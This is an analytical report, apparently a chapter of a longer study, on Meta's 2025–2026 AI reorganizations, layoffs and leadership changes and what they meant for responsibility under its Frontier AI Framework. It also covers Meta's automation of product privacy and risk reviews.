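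Earlier in May, before the split, The Wall Street Journal had reported that senior executives were frustrated over delays to Behemoth and that management changes could follow, according to The Verge's *Meta splits its AI team to speed up rollouts*. Meta was also losing researchers to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Cohere and the French company Mistral, according to Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus*.

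The May change was modest for Llama itself, because people who already knew the models remained in charge of them. Al-Dahle had been head of generative AI and Frenkel a vice president in the same group, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Reorganizes GenAI Team to Accelerate Product Rollouts*. But the models' developers now had a different boss from the people putting the models into WhatsApp and Instagram. The framework relied on "research and/or product teams" to review residual risk, and after May someone had to decide whether research, product or both would do it.

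Cox's wish to make dependencies explicit was useful here because it would have exposed any reliance by AI Products on AGI Foundations for safety assessments. Axios quoted only one sentence about the structure from Cox's memo, which is too little to tell whether he assigned safety testing to either unit. He most likely used "ownership" to mean a team's control over its own work, which need not include the duties in a safety policy.

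### Scale AI and a Chief AI Officer

Cox's arrangement lasted about five weeks. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models, for a 49% stake and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. ETCentric's *Meta Bows Superintelligence Labs, Continues AI Recruitment* describes stakes of this size as a way for Zuckerberg to bring in people without the government scrutiny that taking control of their companies might have attracted.

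On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo to staff. Fortune's *Key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg’s memo on Meta’s new superintelligence AI effort* (2025) reproduces the full text. The new division included "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams" and a new laboratory to develop the next generation of models. Wang would lead the division as Chief AI Officer, a new post at Meta. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, would co-lead it and run AI products and applied research. Zuckerberg's stated goal was "personal superintelligence for everyone", meaning AI that surpasses human abilities.

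Zuckerberg didn't mention safety, risk or the Frontier AI Framework in the memo, or discuss whether Meta would publish the weights of its future models. He introduced eleven recruits from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by their achievements, which included reasoning models, voice, image generation and synthetic data, but described none of them as working on safety. Several had worked on post-training, the stage at which developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, so some may have had relevant experience. Zuckerberg named no one from Scale AI except Wang, so the memo doesn't show whether any of Scale's safety staff moved to Meta with Wang.

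These omissions may mean little. Zuckerberg wrote the memo to introduce new colleagues and raise enthusiasm, and a company can change who approves its models without announcing it there. But he also used the memo to assign responsibilities, telling staff who would lead the division, who would run products, and that Friedman would work with Hayes to settle a role. If Wang was also taking over the approval of models, the announcement of his post would have been a natural place to mention it.

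Two other passages are relevant to safety, though Zuckerberg didn't present them that way. He planned to continue with Llama 4.1 and 4.2 while a separate, small group began research on the next generation. Two groups would therefore be developing models at the same time, and the stronger models would come from the newer group, which had no established routine for testing them at Meta. He also praised the company's structure for letting it act with "vastly greater conviction and boldness". That structure helps when a decision is right, but it may also leave few people able to stop a mistake.

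Wang was a controversial choice. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, noted that Wang was not a computer scientist and that Meta's many AI scientists might resent his appointment. Zuckerberg called him "the most impressive founder of his generation" and emphasized that Scale had helped develop almost all the leading models. Someone without scientific training can still approve releases by relying on expert assessors, but it is then more important that the assessors can tell the approver things he doesn't want to hear.

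In late July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped create ChatGPT, chief scientist of the new group. Zhao had co-founded the group, and Zuckerberg said the appointment formalized a role he already had. Zhao would report to Wang. *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025) cites an unnamed source as saying that Yann LeCun, who remained chief scientist of FAIR, would also report to Wang. In 2024 LeCun's reporting line ran to Cox, so this change is the clearest evidence that authority over research had passed from Cox to Wang.

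### Four units under Wang

Wang reorganized the division on 19 August, seven weeks after Zuckerberg had created it. He divided it into four units, which ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* lists:

- TBD Lab, under Wang himself, would develop Meta's large language models, including Llama. The letters stand for "to be determined".
- FAIR would continue long-term research, with Fergus running its operations and LeCun heading the fundamental research.
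- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, would turn the other units' work into products.
- MSL Infra, under Aparna Ramani, would look after the expensive computing infrastructure.

The change also dissolved AGI Foundations, the unit given Llama in May, according to *Superintelligence is coming*, AllMind AI's summary of Business Insider's report. Hayes had already moved to Threads, Meta's text-based social network.

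Wang aimed to "accelerate" the pursuit of superintelligence and reassigned many of the existing AI employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Restructures AI Group Again in Pursuit of Superintelligence* (2025). He conceded that reorganizations can be disruptive but expected this one to bring "more velocity over the long term" (Goldman, 2025, *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*). He also wrote in the memo, which Business Insider published in full, that most of Meta's senior AI leaders would now report to him, according to The American Bazaar.

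| Date (2025) | Units and their leaders | In overall charge |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Generative AI group: Ahmad Al-Dahle; FAIR: Joelle Pineau | Probably Chris Cox |
| 27 May | AI Products: Connor Hayes; AGI Foundations: Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel; FAIR: Pineau, until the end of the month | Probably Cox |
| 30 June | AI products and applied research: Nat Friedman; foundations teams, FAIR and a new laboratory: Zuckerberg's memo named no heads | Alexandr Wang |
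| Late July | Same units, with Shengjia Zhao as the new group's chief scientist and Yann LeCun as FAIR's | Wang |
| 19 August | TBD Lab: Wang; FAIR: Rob Fergus, with LeCun; Products and Applied Research: Friedman; MSL Infra: Aparna Ramani | Wang |

The August plan may also have affected which models the framework covered. Meta was considering using other companies' models in its products, ETCentric noted, citing The New York Times. The framework applied to models that Meta was "developing for release or deployment". If Meta used a licensed model in its assistant instead of one of its own, the assistant might have the same dangerous capabilities without Meta having to assess them under the framework. The developer's own policy, if it had one, might cover the model.

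### Who was left of the leadership team

None of the four people who ran FAIR, Llama or the AI products at the end of May headed a unit in August. Pineau had left, Hayes had changed jobs, and the unit that Al-Dahle and Frenkel had led together no longer existed. Cox remained chief product officer, as far as the announcements show, but Wang now led the teams that Cox had reorganized in May.

Meta never disclosed who was on the leadership team, so it is unclear whether this emptied it. If the team consisted of the heads of research, models and products, nearly all of them had left or lost the relevant post within five months of Llama 4's release. But the framework also mentioned company leaders from several disciplines, and it listed specialists in law, policy, privacy and compliance among the experts who might contribute to a risk assessment. None of the announcements involved those departments.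 Any lawyer or policy executive who was on the team in February could have stayed on it throughout and kept some memory of how the first decisions had gone.

The people who did the assessments are even harder to trace through the reorganizations. According to the model card, the red team for Llama 4 included experts in cybersecurity, attacks on machine-learning systems and harmful content, some with knowledge of particular regions. Meta did not reveal which unit employed them. They may have been in the generative AI group, which went through all three reorganizations, or in a central safety or security department that none of them affected. An announcement that lists only units and their leaders doesn't show which. HSE's method for reorganizing a hazardous site would have required Meta to match each assessment task to a person in the new structure. Meta may have done so privately.

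There is no evidence from these months that Meta cancelled a safety duty or released a dangerous model. None of its releases clearly surpassed competitors' models, so the framework's stricter rules may never have applied. The risk came afterward, because TBD Lab was set up to build models that would reach the frontier, under leaders who had not been at Meta when it wrote the framework.

### The case for a single head

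Meta justified putting everything under Wang as a way to move faster. Zuckerberg wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google, and Llama 4 had shown that the existing arrangement wasn't working well enough. In his August memo, Wang argued that taking superintelligence seriously meant organizing around research, products and infrastructure. A single head could move staff and computing power between them without negotiating with another executive. Mike Proulx, an analyst at the research firm Forrester whom Goldman interviewed, thought that a "concerted focus" would give Meta a goal to rally around. He wasn't worried by the constant changes, which he considered normal in a new and fast-moving technology.

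Daniel Newman of Futurum Group, another research firm, was more cautious and expected the new team to need time to adjust before it could develop more competitive models. Meta's own explanations also invite some scepticism about the structure. It gave speed as the reason for splitting its AI teams in May, combining them in June and dividing them again in August, though in August it kept them under one person.

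The same reasoning can support a single head on safety grounds, although Meta did not make that argument in the June memo. When research, models and products have separate leaders, each can assume that another has dealt with a risk. If one person is in charge of all three, an outsider at least knows whom to ask. Cox had probably been in a similar position before June, but unlike Wang, who worked only on AI, he had other products to think about as chief product officer.

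This arrangement was weak because Wang also ran TBD Lab. If he approved its models as Chief AI Officer, he would be judging his own laboratory's work, and his reputation depended on how quickly that laboratory caught up. Friedman, Zhao and Ramani could not provide an independent check because they all reported to him. Someone outside the division would have to do it, such as an internal auditor or a board committee. Meta gave the Chief AI Officer the power to approve deployments in April 2026, but Zuckerberg did not mention this power in the June 2025 memo that created the post.

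## October 2025 and after, the cuts to FAIR and later reorganizations

On 22 October 2025, two months after dividing Meta Superintelligence Labs into four units, Alexandr Wang told staff that the division would cut about 600 of its several thousand jobs. The cuts affected FAIR, the AI product teams and the infrastructure group. TBD Lab, Wang's language-model group, lost no jobs and kept hiring. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) first reported the cuts, based on Wang's memo. Bloomberg News also reviewed the memo for *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025), published by Bloomberg Law. Meta confirmed the cuts the same day, according to *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025), an Associated Press story in Virginia Business.

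*Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers* (Buntz, 2025) reported that the cuts left the division with just under 3,000 jobs, so Wang had removed roughly one in six.

### Wang's reasons and the terms

Meta had concluded that its older AI teams were too bureaucratic, according to Axios. Wang wrote that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and each person would be "more load-bearing" and have more scope. He was writing about decisions in general, which would include those about testing and releasing models unless Meta made an exception for them.

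Buntz reported that unnamed people told CNBC the AI unit was "bloated" and that FAIR and the product teams were competing for computing resources. Wang's group from Scale AI had inherited this problem. According to Fortune (2025), The Information reported in September 2023 that many of the FAIR researchers behind Llama had left after a fight over computing power with another Meta team, whose rival model the company eventually abandoned. Two of those researchers went on to found Mistral. Layoffs can reduce this competition by cutting the number of projects that need chips, though they don't add any chips.

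Wang had also favoured small teams before he worked at Meta. In April 2025, after Llama 4's poor reception, Mark Zuckerberg called him for advice, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg described the memo on a podcast in October 2026. He recalled its first principle as "you don't need a lot of people" and that what matters is "talent density", and its second as a willingness to start from scratch. If Zuckerberg remembered this correctly, the October 2025 cuts at least partly carried out an existing plan. Wang could hardly have based that plan on a close study of who did what at Meta, though managers may have done one before choosing the 600 to cut.

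The people who lost their jobs remained employees until 21 November, on what Meta called a "non-working notice period". Buntz reported that they lost access to internal systems immediately, and that severance was 16 weeks of pay plus two weeks for each year of service. Meta encouraged them to apply for other jobs in the company and expected most to find one. "We need their skills in other parts of the company," Wang wrote. If most did move, far fewer than 600 people left Meta, even though the AI division lost that many.

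Companies often cut off departing employees' access at once to protect their secrets, which prevents those employees from spending the notice period finishing a test or explaining it to a successor. HSE's mapping of tasks before a change avoids this problem. At Meta, any duty that existed only in someone's head or private notes on 22 October would have been hard to recover the next day.

### Which teams lost people

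Wang's memo named the affected units but, as far as the press accounts show, not the teams within them. Buntz reported that a notice Meta filed with the state of California listed at least 318 layoffs at its Menlo Park headquarters, but this does not show what those employees worked on. Storyboard18, an Indian business publication, wrote that the cuts fell disproportionately on FAIR, but it gave no number, and the larger outlets named FAIR as only one of three affected units.

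The best-documented cuts within FAIR were to the team of Yuandong Tian, a research director there. He wrote in an online post, quoted by the certification company AI CERTs, that "several of my team members + myself are impacted". AI CERTs says Tian's group had worked on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, until Meta moved it to emergency debugging around the launch of Llama 4. Tian's post is first-hand evidence that his team lost people. AI CERTs is a much weaker source for what the team worked on, though its description fits other remarks attributed to him.

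Those remarks concern Jiaxun Cui, a new researcher whom Tian had recommended for Meta's reinforcement learning team. After the layoffs, Cui compared Meta to *Squid Game*, the television series in which contestants are eliminated, and complained that it had deactivated the accounts of many new hires with PhDs. Tian apologized publicly and wrote that Cui had ended up doing no reinforcement learning research and had instead been caught in "endless departmental restructuring", according to Longport's *Meta layoffs follow-up*, a translation that may not preserve his exact words. Another graduate from the same intake had started on 18 August, according to a post in SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs*. That was one day before Wang announced the four units and about nine weeks before the cuts.

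None of this establishes that FAIR lost safety staff. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but also to improve their mathematics or coding, and Tian doesn't mention safety tests or red teaming in his quoted comments. Saying that his group helped carry out the framework would be a guess.

Meta had never disclosed where its testers worked, so it is unclear whether the October cuts affected anyone who assessed models under the Frontier AI Framework. The cuts would not have affected testers in TBD Lab or a central security department. If the testers worked in FAIR, infrastructure or a product team, some may have lost their jobs, and TBD Lab may have lost testers it had expected to borrow.

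However, Superintelligence Labs also added a safety researcher a month before it cut 600 jobs. Zifan Wang has worked there on AI safety, red teaming and the robustness of agents since September 2025, according to *Zifan Wang*, a profile in The Org's directory of company staff. Wang previously headed SEAL, Scale AI's research group for safety and evaluation, so at least one of Scale's safety researchers followed its chief executive to Meta. One hire is not enough to tell whether the number of safety staff rose or fell overall, and the profile does not list Wang's unit.

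Meta also cut some of the staff who review new products for privacy and legal risk, but those reviews are separate from the framework's model assessments.

### A new head of AI products, and LeCun's exit

Five days after the layoffs, Meta moved Vishal Shah, who had led its metaverse work for four years, to Superintelligence Labs to lead AI product under Nat Friedman. Shah was the third executive in five months to take a leading role there, after Connor Hayes and Friedman. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025), which relied on a person familiar with an internal memo, described the transfer as a sign that Meta was still working out how to structure its teams. Whoever reviewed a model's residual risk on the product side now had another new manager, whose background was in Instagram and virtual reality.

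Yann LeCun's departure attracted much more attention. The Financial Times reported on 11 November that he planned to leave and start a company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025). LeCun confirmed this on 19 November and said he would leave at the end of the year, after 12 years at Meta.

LeCun's stated reason for leaving, in a Facebook post quoted by Channels TV (2025), was that he was creating a startup "to continue the Advanced Machine Intelligence research program" he had pursued with colleagues for several years. The company, AMI Labs, aims to build what he calls world models, AI systems that understand physics and have persistent memory. By December it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $3.5 billion, according to Smith (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup*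 (2025) reported that Meta planned to become a partner of the startup, although the two sides had not settled the details.

Others connected LeCun's exit to the reorganization. Storyboard18 wrote that observers widely saw his move under Wang and the October layoffs as signs of a smaller role for FAIR. LeCun also disagreed with Meta's decision to put most of its effort into large language models, which he had long argued would not lead to truly intelligent machines. These reasons for leaving are plausible but inferred, and he did not give them in the announcement.

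LeCun was a senior scientist who openly disagreed with Meta's main bet because he doubted that language models would work. A safety process needs people who will object to releasing a dangerous model, and his disagreement was not about that. He has also been among the best-known sceptics of the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe. Meta lost an independent voice on research strategy when he left, but there is no sign that he had a role in approving models under the framework.

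### Layoffs and reassignments in 2026

The cuts of 2026 were larger but less clearly aimed at AI. In January Meta cut between 10% and 15% of Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, and shut several game studios, according to Quartz (2026). In April, the month it published its rewritten framework, it told employees it would lay off 8,000 of them, or 10% of the workforce, on 20 May. Basic severance for American staff followed the same formula as in October 2025.

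Two days before the layoffs, Meta announced that it would reassign another 7,000 people to new AI work, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. That is more than twice as many people as Superintelligence Labs had after the October cuts. These figures cover the whole company, so it is unclear from them how many of the 8,000 came from the AI division or how many of the 7,000 joined it. The May changes may have altered the staffing of model assessment more than the October changes did, or they may not have altered it at all.

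Meta was also trying to make teams much smaller. An internal presentation obtained by Reuters describes "AI-native" teams of three to five people doing work that had taken between 10 and 20, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*. Executives had visited Asian startups organized this way, and the company experimented with such "pods" in February. The plan extended Wang's reasoning to other parts of Meta, with AI tools making up for the missing labour. A team of four has little room for someone whose main job is to look for problems. Someone outside the team would have to do that work, or one of the four would do it alongside building the product.

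The AI division's top leadership was more stable. Wang still led Superintelligence Labs in October 2026, and as far as reports from that summer and autumn show, he and Friedman had by then both kept their posts for over a year. Below them, researchers continued to come and go. Luke Metz joined in August 2026, a few months after returning to OpenAI from the startup Thinking Machines (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the same startup whom Meta had hired shortly before the October cuts, was leaving by September. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he had delayed his departure until Meta had successfully launched its Muse models and assistant.

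### Clearer responsibility or fewer objections

Wang had a point about conversations, because a smaller organization makes it easier to find out who ran a test, who read the results and who approved the release, as does having a single head. People may also check more carefully when they know that nobody later in the process will catch a mistake.

But some conversations prevent mistakes. Suppose that six people used to see the results of a model's biology tests before its release, and now only two do, both from the lab that built the model. The decision is faster and it is clear who made it, but people are less likely to notice that the testers used an early checkpoint, or to ask why they never tried the model with laboratory software. A researcher on a neighbouring team with no formal power could have asked after reading the results out of curiosity, and that researcher would not appear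 on any list of safety staff.

Making each person more "load-bearing" has a similar drawback. If a duty depends on one researcher, it is clear whom to ask only until that person leaves. Tulloch stayed for about a year. He was willing to wait for the Muse launch before leaving, which presumably gave colleagues time to take over his work, while the people laid off in October had no time to hand over theirs.

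Those who remained were under considerable pressure. Wang recounted on the podcast that Witman covered that Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, repeatedly took him aside at a gathering of executives in late 2025 to tell him that the new model "has to work", because failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Li was doing her job, and as an executive outside the AI division she could speak bluntly to its head. A safety assessor would need the same freedom to tell Wang that the model must wait, but would find it harder to speak up while working under him and having just seen one in six colleagues lose their jobs.

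Both accounts predict faster decisions, so speed can't show which is right. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, the first Superintelligence Labs model that Meta described as frontier-class. The release is evidence that the smaller organization could build a competitive model, but it doesn't show whether the organization kept the people who would have objected to a dangerous one.

Internal records could settle much of it. A list of who held each of the framework's duties on 21 October and on 23 October would show whether any had been left unassigned. A record of how often reviewers asked for more testing, and how often an executive overruled them, would be even more informative. If such requests became rarer after the cuts while users and outside researchers found more problems in released models, objectors had probably left or stopped speaking up. If both the requests and the problems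 declined, Wang's view would be more plausible. Records could also show whether people who had delayed or challenged a release were laid off at a higher rate than colleagues in similar jobs.

Meta has not published such records. Former employees could provide part of the answer by describing a test that stopped or a warning that nobody acted on, but Tian and Cui complained about constant restructuring and wasted research time. Their complaints lend some support to the worry that Meta lost knowledge during the restructuring, though they don't show that it lost a safety check.

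### FAIR in late 2026

FAIR survived these changes as a separate laboratory within Superintelligence Labs. Its head is Rob Fergus, who helped found it with LeCun and later spent five years at Google DeepMind. Meta brought him back in May 2025 to replace Joelle Pineau, according to Digital Watch's *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab*. This was three months after Meta published the Frontier AI Framework. When LeCun left, FAIR lost its last well-known leader from the period when Meta wrote the framework.

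Fergus was probably still in charge in late 2026. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) called him the head of FAIR in June, and AI Engineer describes him as leading the laboratory's longer-term research in an undated profile that mentions results Meta reported in 2026. In the same month as the Axios report, Hale (2026) reported in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* that Dawn Song had become Meta's vice president of AI research, a title similar to the one Pineau held while she ran FAIR. But Song, one of three founders of the security company Virtue AI whom Meta hired that June, was to report to Friedman, while her co-founder Sanmi Koyejo would report to Fergus. Song's appointment therefore seems to have created a second senior research post outside FAIR without changing Fergus's position.

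Months before the layoffs, LeCun responded to insiders who thought FAIR was "dying a slow death" by calling the changes there "a new beginning", with a focus on long-term research. Both descriptions were partly right. FAIR is smaller, and it has lost its founder and its central place in Meta's AI work. It still publishes papers, code and models, including V-JEPA 2, which learns from video to predict what will happen next. V-JEPA 2 has helped robot arms pick up and place objects they were not specifically trained to handle. LeCun left to pursue similar research. TBD Lab develops the language models most likely to reach the framework's thresholds.

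## The automation of product risk reviews, May 2025 to March 2026

In October 2025, the same week it cut about 600 AI jobs, Meta announced cuts in a separate department that reviews new Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp features before they launch. Meta had been automating those reviews since the spring. In May, the US public radio network NPR had reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of them and was considering automating reviews related to AI safety, among other subjects. The 90% figure referred to reviews of product features, not evaluations of Meta's most advanced models.

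### What the reviews are for

A product risk review is a check that Meta makes before it launches or changes a feature. Reviewers ask, for instance, whether the change could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. An edition of Meta's *Privacy progress update* with figures up to the end of 2023 put the number of privacy reviews at 1,200 a month. By January 2025 it was 1,400, according to Meta (2025). A newer edition of the update gives 1,800, but this counts a broader "risk review" that includes privacy, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figures.

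Meta is legally required to conduct privacy reviews. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, ordered Facebook to stop misleading people about their privacy. In July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order. The company had allegedly let outside apps collect data about their users' friends, even when those friends had chosen stricter privacy settings. A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020, and the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) set out the new rules.

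Meta must conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice that uses personal information, and must record whether it approved the change, attached conditions or rejected it. If the risk is material, as with a product aimed at children or one that handles health data, Meta must also write a fuller statement that includes any known safeguards it chose not to adopt and its reasons.

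The order is much more specific about responsibility than the Frontier AI Framework was in 2025. One of the officers in charge must be the Chief Privacy Officer for Product, whom Meta can remove only if most members of an independent board committee vote to do so. Michel Protti already held that office when the court approved the settlement, according to *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (Protti, 2020). Mark Zuckerberg must certify to the FTC every quarter that the company is complying, and he could face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. An outside assessor, whom the FTC must approve, evaluates the privacy program every two years and regularly meets the board committee without management present.

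These requirements concern personal information. The order doesn't require Meta to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon. It also doesn't require a person to conduct each privacy review, and it directs Meta to update the program in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods" of controlling risk. Automation therefore does not in itself break the order, but an automated review would still have to assess the risks.

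### The old process and NPR's report

When people ran the process, experts from several departments evaluated each project and decided what had to change before launch. For AI products, according to Meta's job advertisement *Privacy Program Manager, AI Product*, the program manager worked with product managers and with legal, public policy, marketing and security staff, and tried to build a consensus among them. If they could not agree, the dispute went to product and policy leaders and ultimately to the chief executive. Once engineers had built the agreed safeguards, a technical review verified them.

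Under the old process, experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start, according to Protti in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, which Meta published in March 2026.

NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) described the replacement, based on internal documents. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receive an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, which identified the risks and what the team had to do about them. Before launch, the team would verify that it had done this. People would no longer review projects by default, but would still review some, such as those with new risks, if the product team decided they should.

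Protti had told employees in March that Meta was "empowering product teams", and the rollout sped up in April and May. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, youth risk and "integrity", its term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods. Users in the European Union might notice less change, because Meta's Irish headquarters would still control product and data decisions for the EU.

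Risk assessors used to have to approve every update, but under this plan product teams would approve most of them. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch. He said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable. She thought automatic flagging could cut duplicated work, but wanted people to check the systems.

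### An Instagram feature under both systems

Suppose Instagram's developers want to build a feature called Meetups. It uses the concerts and football matches that people have tagged in their photos to suggest group chats with others who were there. Both teenagers and adults can use it.

Under the old process, the product manager describes Meetups on a form, and a program manager brings together experts in privacy, law, policy and security. One of them asks how long Instagram will keep the location data, and the group settles on 30 days. Another notices that an adult could use Meetups to find out where a teenager spends the weekend and then start a chat, so the group asks for separate chats for under-18s. The product manager objects that this will ruin the feature, and the question goes to more senior people, who side with the reviewers. Engineers make both changes, a technical review verifies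 them, and Meetups launches weeks later than planned.

Under the new process, the product manager states in the questionnaire that Meetups uses location data, that under-18s can join, and that Instagram will not collect any new kind of information. The system immediately returns a list of requirements, including a deadline for deleting the location data. The engineers comply, an automated test confirms the deletion, and Meetups launches that week.

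Whether the system catches the danger to teenagers depends mainly on whether Meta already has a rule about chats between adults and minors. If it does, the system applies the rule every time, whereas a tired reviewer might forget it. If it doesn't, an expert will see Meetups only if the software flags something about it as unusual or the product manager, who has a launch date to meet, asks for a review.

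### Meta's replies

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that Meta sent Fortune a similar statement but neither confirmed nor denied the details of NPR's report.

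Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, went further in an interview with the IAPP, a professional association for privacy workers. He accused NPR of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and said that AI "is not making risk decisions at Meta". But he confirmed that the process used a questionnaire and gave an instant decision. He said Meta had looked at the decisions its reviewers kept making and identified which ones it could turn into rules for a system to apply. His example was a set of rules for deleting data. A person would take over, he said, if the automated review flagged an issue or reached something the rules did not cover.

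Sherman also said the new process would begin with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. This largely confirms NPR's list of sensitive areas. It is also consistent with Meta's statement about low-risk decisions, because a sensitive area can contain many routine questions, such as whether a teenager's new account is private by default.

### Applying rules and making judgements

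Much of this disagreement is about what the software does. It might apply a rule written by people, for example that a product must delete location data within 30 days. Someone considered the risk when choosing that rule, anyone can read it, and the same facts always lead to the same result. The software might instead use a language model to judge from a description whether a product seems dangerous. This could work for products that the rules' writers didn't anticipate, but the model's answer may vary with the wording of the description, and it can be hard to find out why the model gave it.

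In a conference talk, *Privacy Review for Non-Maniacs*, Meta engineers Cohn-Gordon and Fonarov (2026) described the rule-based part. They compared the old kind of review to making programmers submit screenshots to prove that their code passes its tests, when a computer could run the tests. A script that checks whether Meta can delete all the relevant data is better evidence than a screenshot. They reported that Meta has about 500 requirements and that automated verifiers now check roughly half of them.

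For requirements like these, Sherman was right, since people made the risk decision when they wrote the rule. The 90% figure is also less alarming if most reviews raise questions that Meta has already answered. But deciding that a project is routine is also a judgement about risk, and it may be the most important one, because it determines whether an expert looks at the project. In NPR's account, product teams made that judgement, while Sherman described a system that passed difficult cases to people. Neither NPR nor Sherman explained how the software would recognize a danger for which nobody had written a rule, or what would happen if a product team misunderstood its own product and answered the questionnaire wrongly.

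### The October cuts

Protti announced the job cuts in a memo that Business Insider obtained. He wrote that Meta had made "significant progress" in risk management, according to Srivastava's *Meta to replace manual reviews with automation in new restructuring move*. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes a passage stating that, with a more automated process, "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did".

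Protti gave no number. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) attributes the figure of more than 100 to insiders who spoke to The New York Times. Most of those let go reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees* gives the Times' figure as at least 100 people laid off or moved to other jobs, so fewer than 100 may have left the company.

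It is unclear what share of the reviewers this was. At the end of 2023, Meta had more than 3,000 product, engineering and operations staff who worked mainly on privacy. A hundred people would be about 3% of that group but could be a much larger share of those who conducted reviews. One of the affected teams consisted of product risk program managers, who probably brought reviewers together. Meta also merged its Global Security & Privacy team with two others into a new unit called Regulatory Compliance Programs.

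CPO Magazine wrote that the cuts also affected staff responsible for AI safety, but it named only teams that worked on privacy, security and the administration of reviews. Its article is therefore weak evidence that Meta lost anyone who tested frontier models.

Protti's explanation is plausible. Radical Compliance, a blog about corporate compliance, wrote that Meta had spent years building its program and might well have outgrown some manual work. The blog also noted that the quoted parts of the memo mention automation but not AI, and that some companies use AI as an excuse for layoffs they already wanted. Executives may also have acted out of frustration with the risk team for slowing down product development, according to reports cited by The Week.

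The cuts also affect Meta's ability to have people handle the difficult cases, as it said they would. Protti told staff that automating routine decisions would free them for "the most complex and high-impact challenges". Experts will have more time for those challenges only if the software saves more of their time than the layoffs removed, and Meta has not published figures for either.

### The system in March 2026

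By March 2026 Meta was turning its privacy review into a company-wide Risk Review program with, in Protti's words, "AI at its core". The AI fills in forms, finds the requirements that apply to a product, and scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still working. It usually does "a first pass", and experts check its work and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. Protti wanted manual processes to be "the fallback", but said that AI strengthens human judgement without replacing it.

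This is a larger role for AI than the one Sherman described in 2025, because finding a problem in a product proposal often requires judgement, while looking up the deletion rule for location data does not. How much authority the AI has depends on what Protti meant by double-checking. People still approve each feature if an expert confirms every result before launch, but if experts check a sample afterwards, the AI has in effect approved the rest. The Week's account from October suggests the latter for low-risk updates, which AI would review and people would audit later. Checking all 1,800 monthly reviews in depth, or about 85 every working day, would also take many experts.

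People do seem to remain in charge when a product is new. According to Meta's newer progress update, senior experts decide when existing requirements don't cover a product, as with "certain AI products", and Meta then turns their decision into a requirement for later products. That is sensible as long as the later products resemble the first, but AI products may not, because two chatbots can look identical on a questionnaire and behave differently if they run on different models. Meta also says in the update that privacy is now a core part of engineers' performance evaluations, which partly answers Krieger's complaint about incentives.

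Protti wrote that "the results are clear" and that outcomes were "dramatically better", but he published no error rate or audit result. Cohn-Gordon and Fonarov called the new reviews faster and more effective, also without measurements. The most useful number would be the share of automatically cleared features that experts would have changed or stopped. Meta could estimate it by giving a random sample of those features to experts who don't know what the system decided. Even a low rate could matter. If software handled 90% of 1,800 monthly reviews and wrongly cleared 1% of them, about 16 flawed features would launch every month. But human reviewers also miss problems, so without their error rate no one can tell whether automation made the reviews better or worse.

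The privacy part should eventually get an independent evaluation. If Meta revises a safeguard during an assessment period, the FTC order requires the outside assessor to evaluate the revised version separately, without relying mainly on management's assurances. Under the order's timetable, the assessment period covering most of the rollout probably ends in spring 2027.

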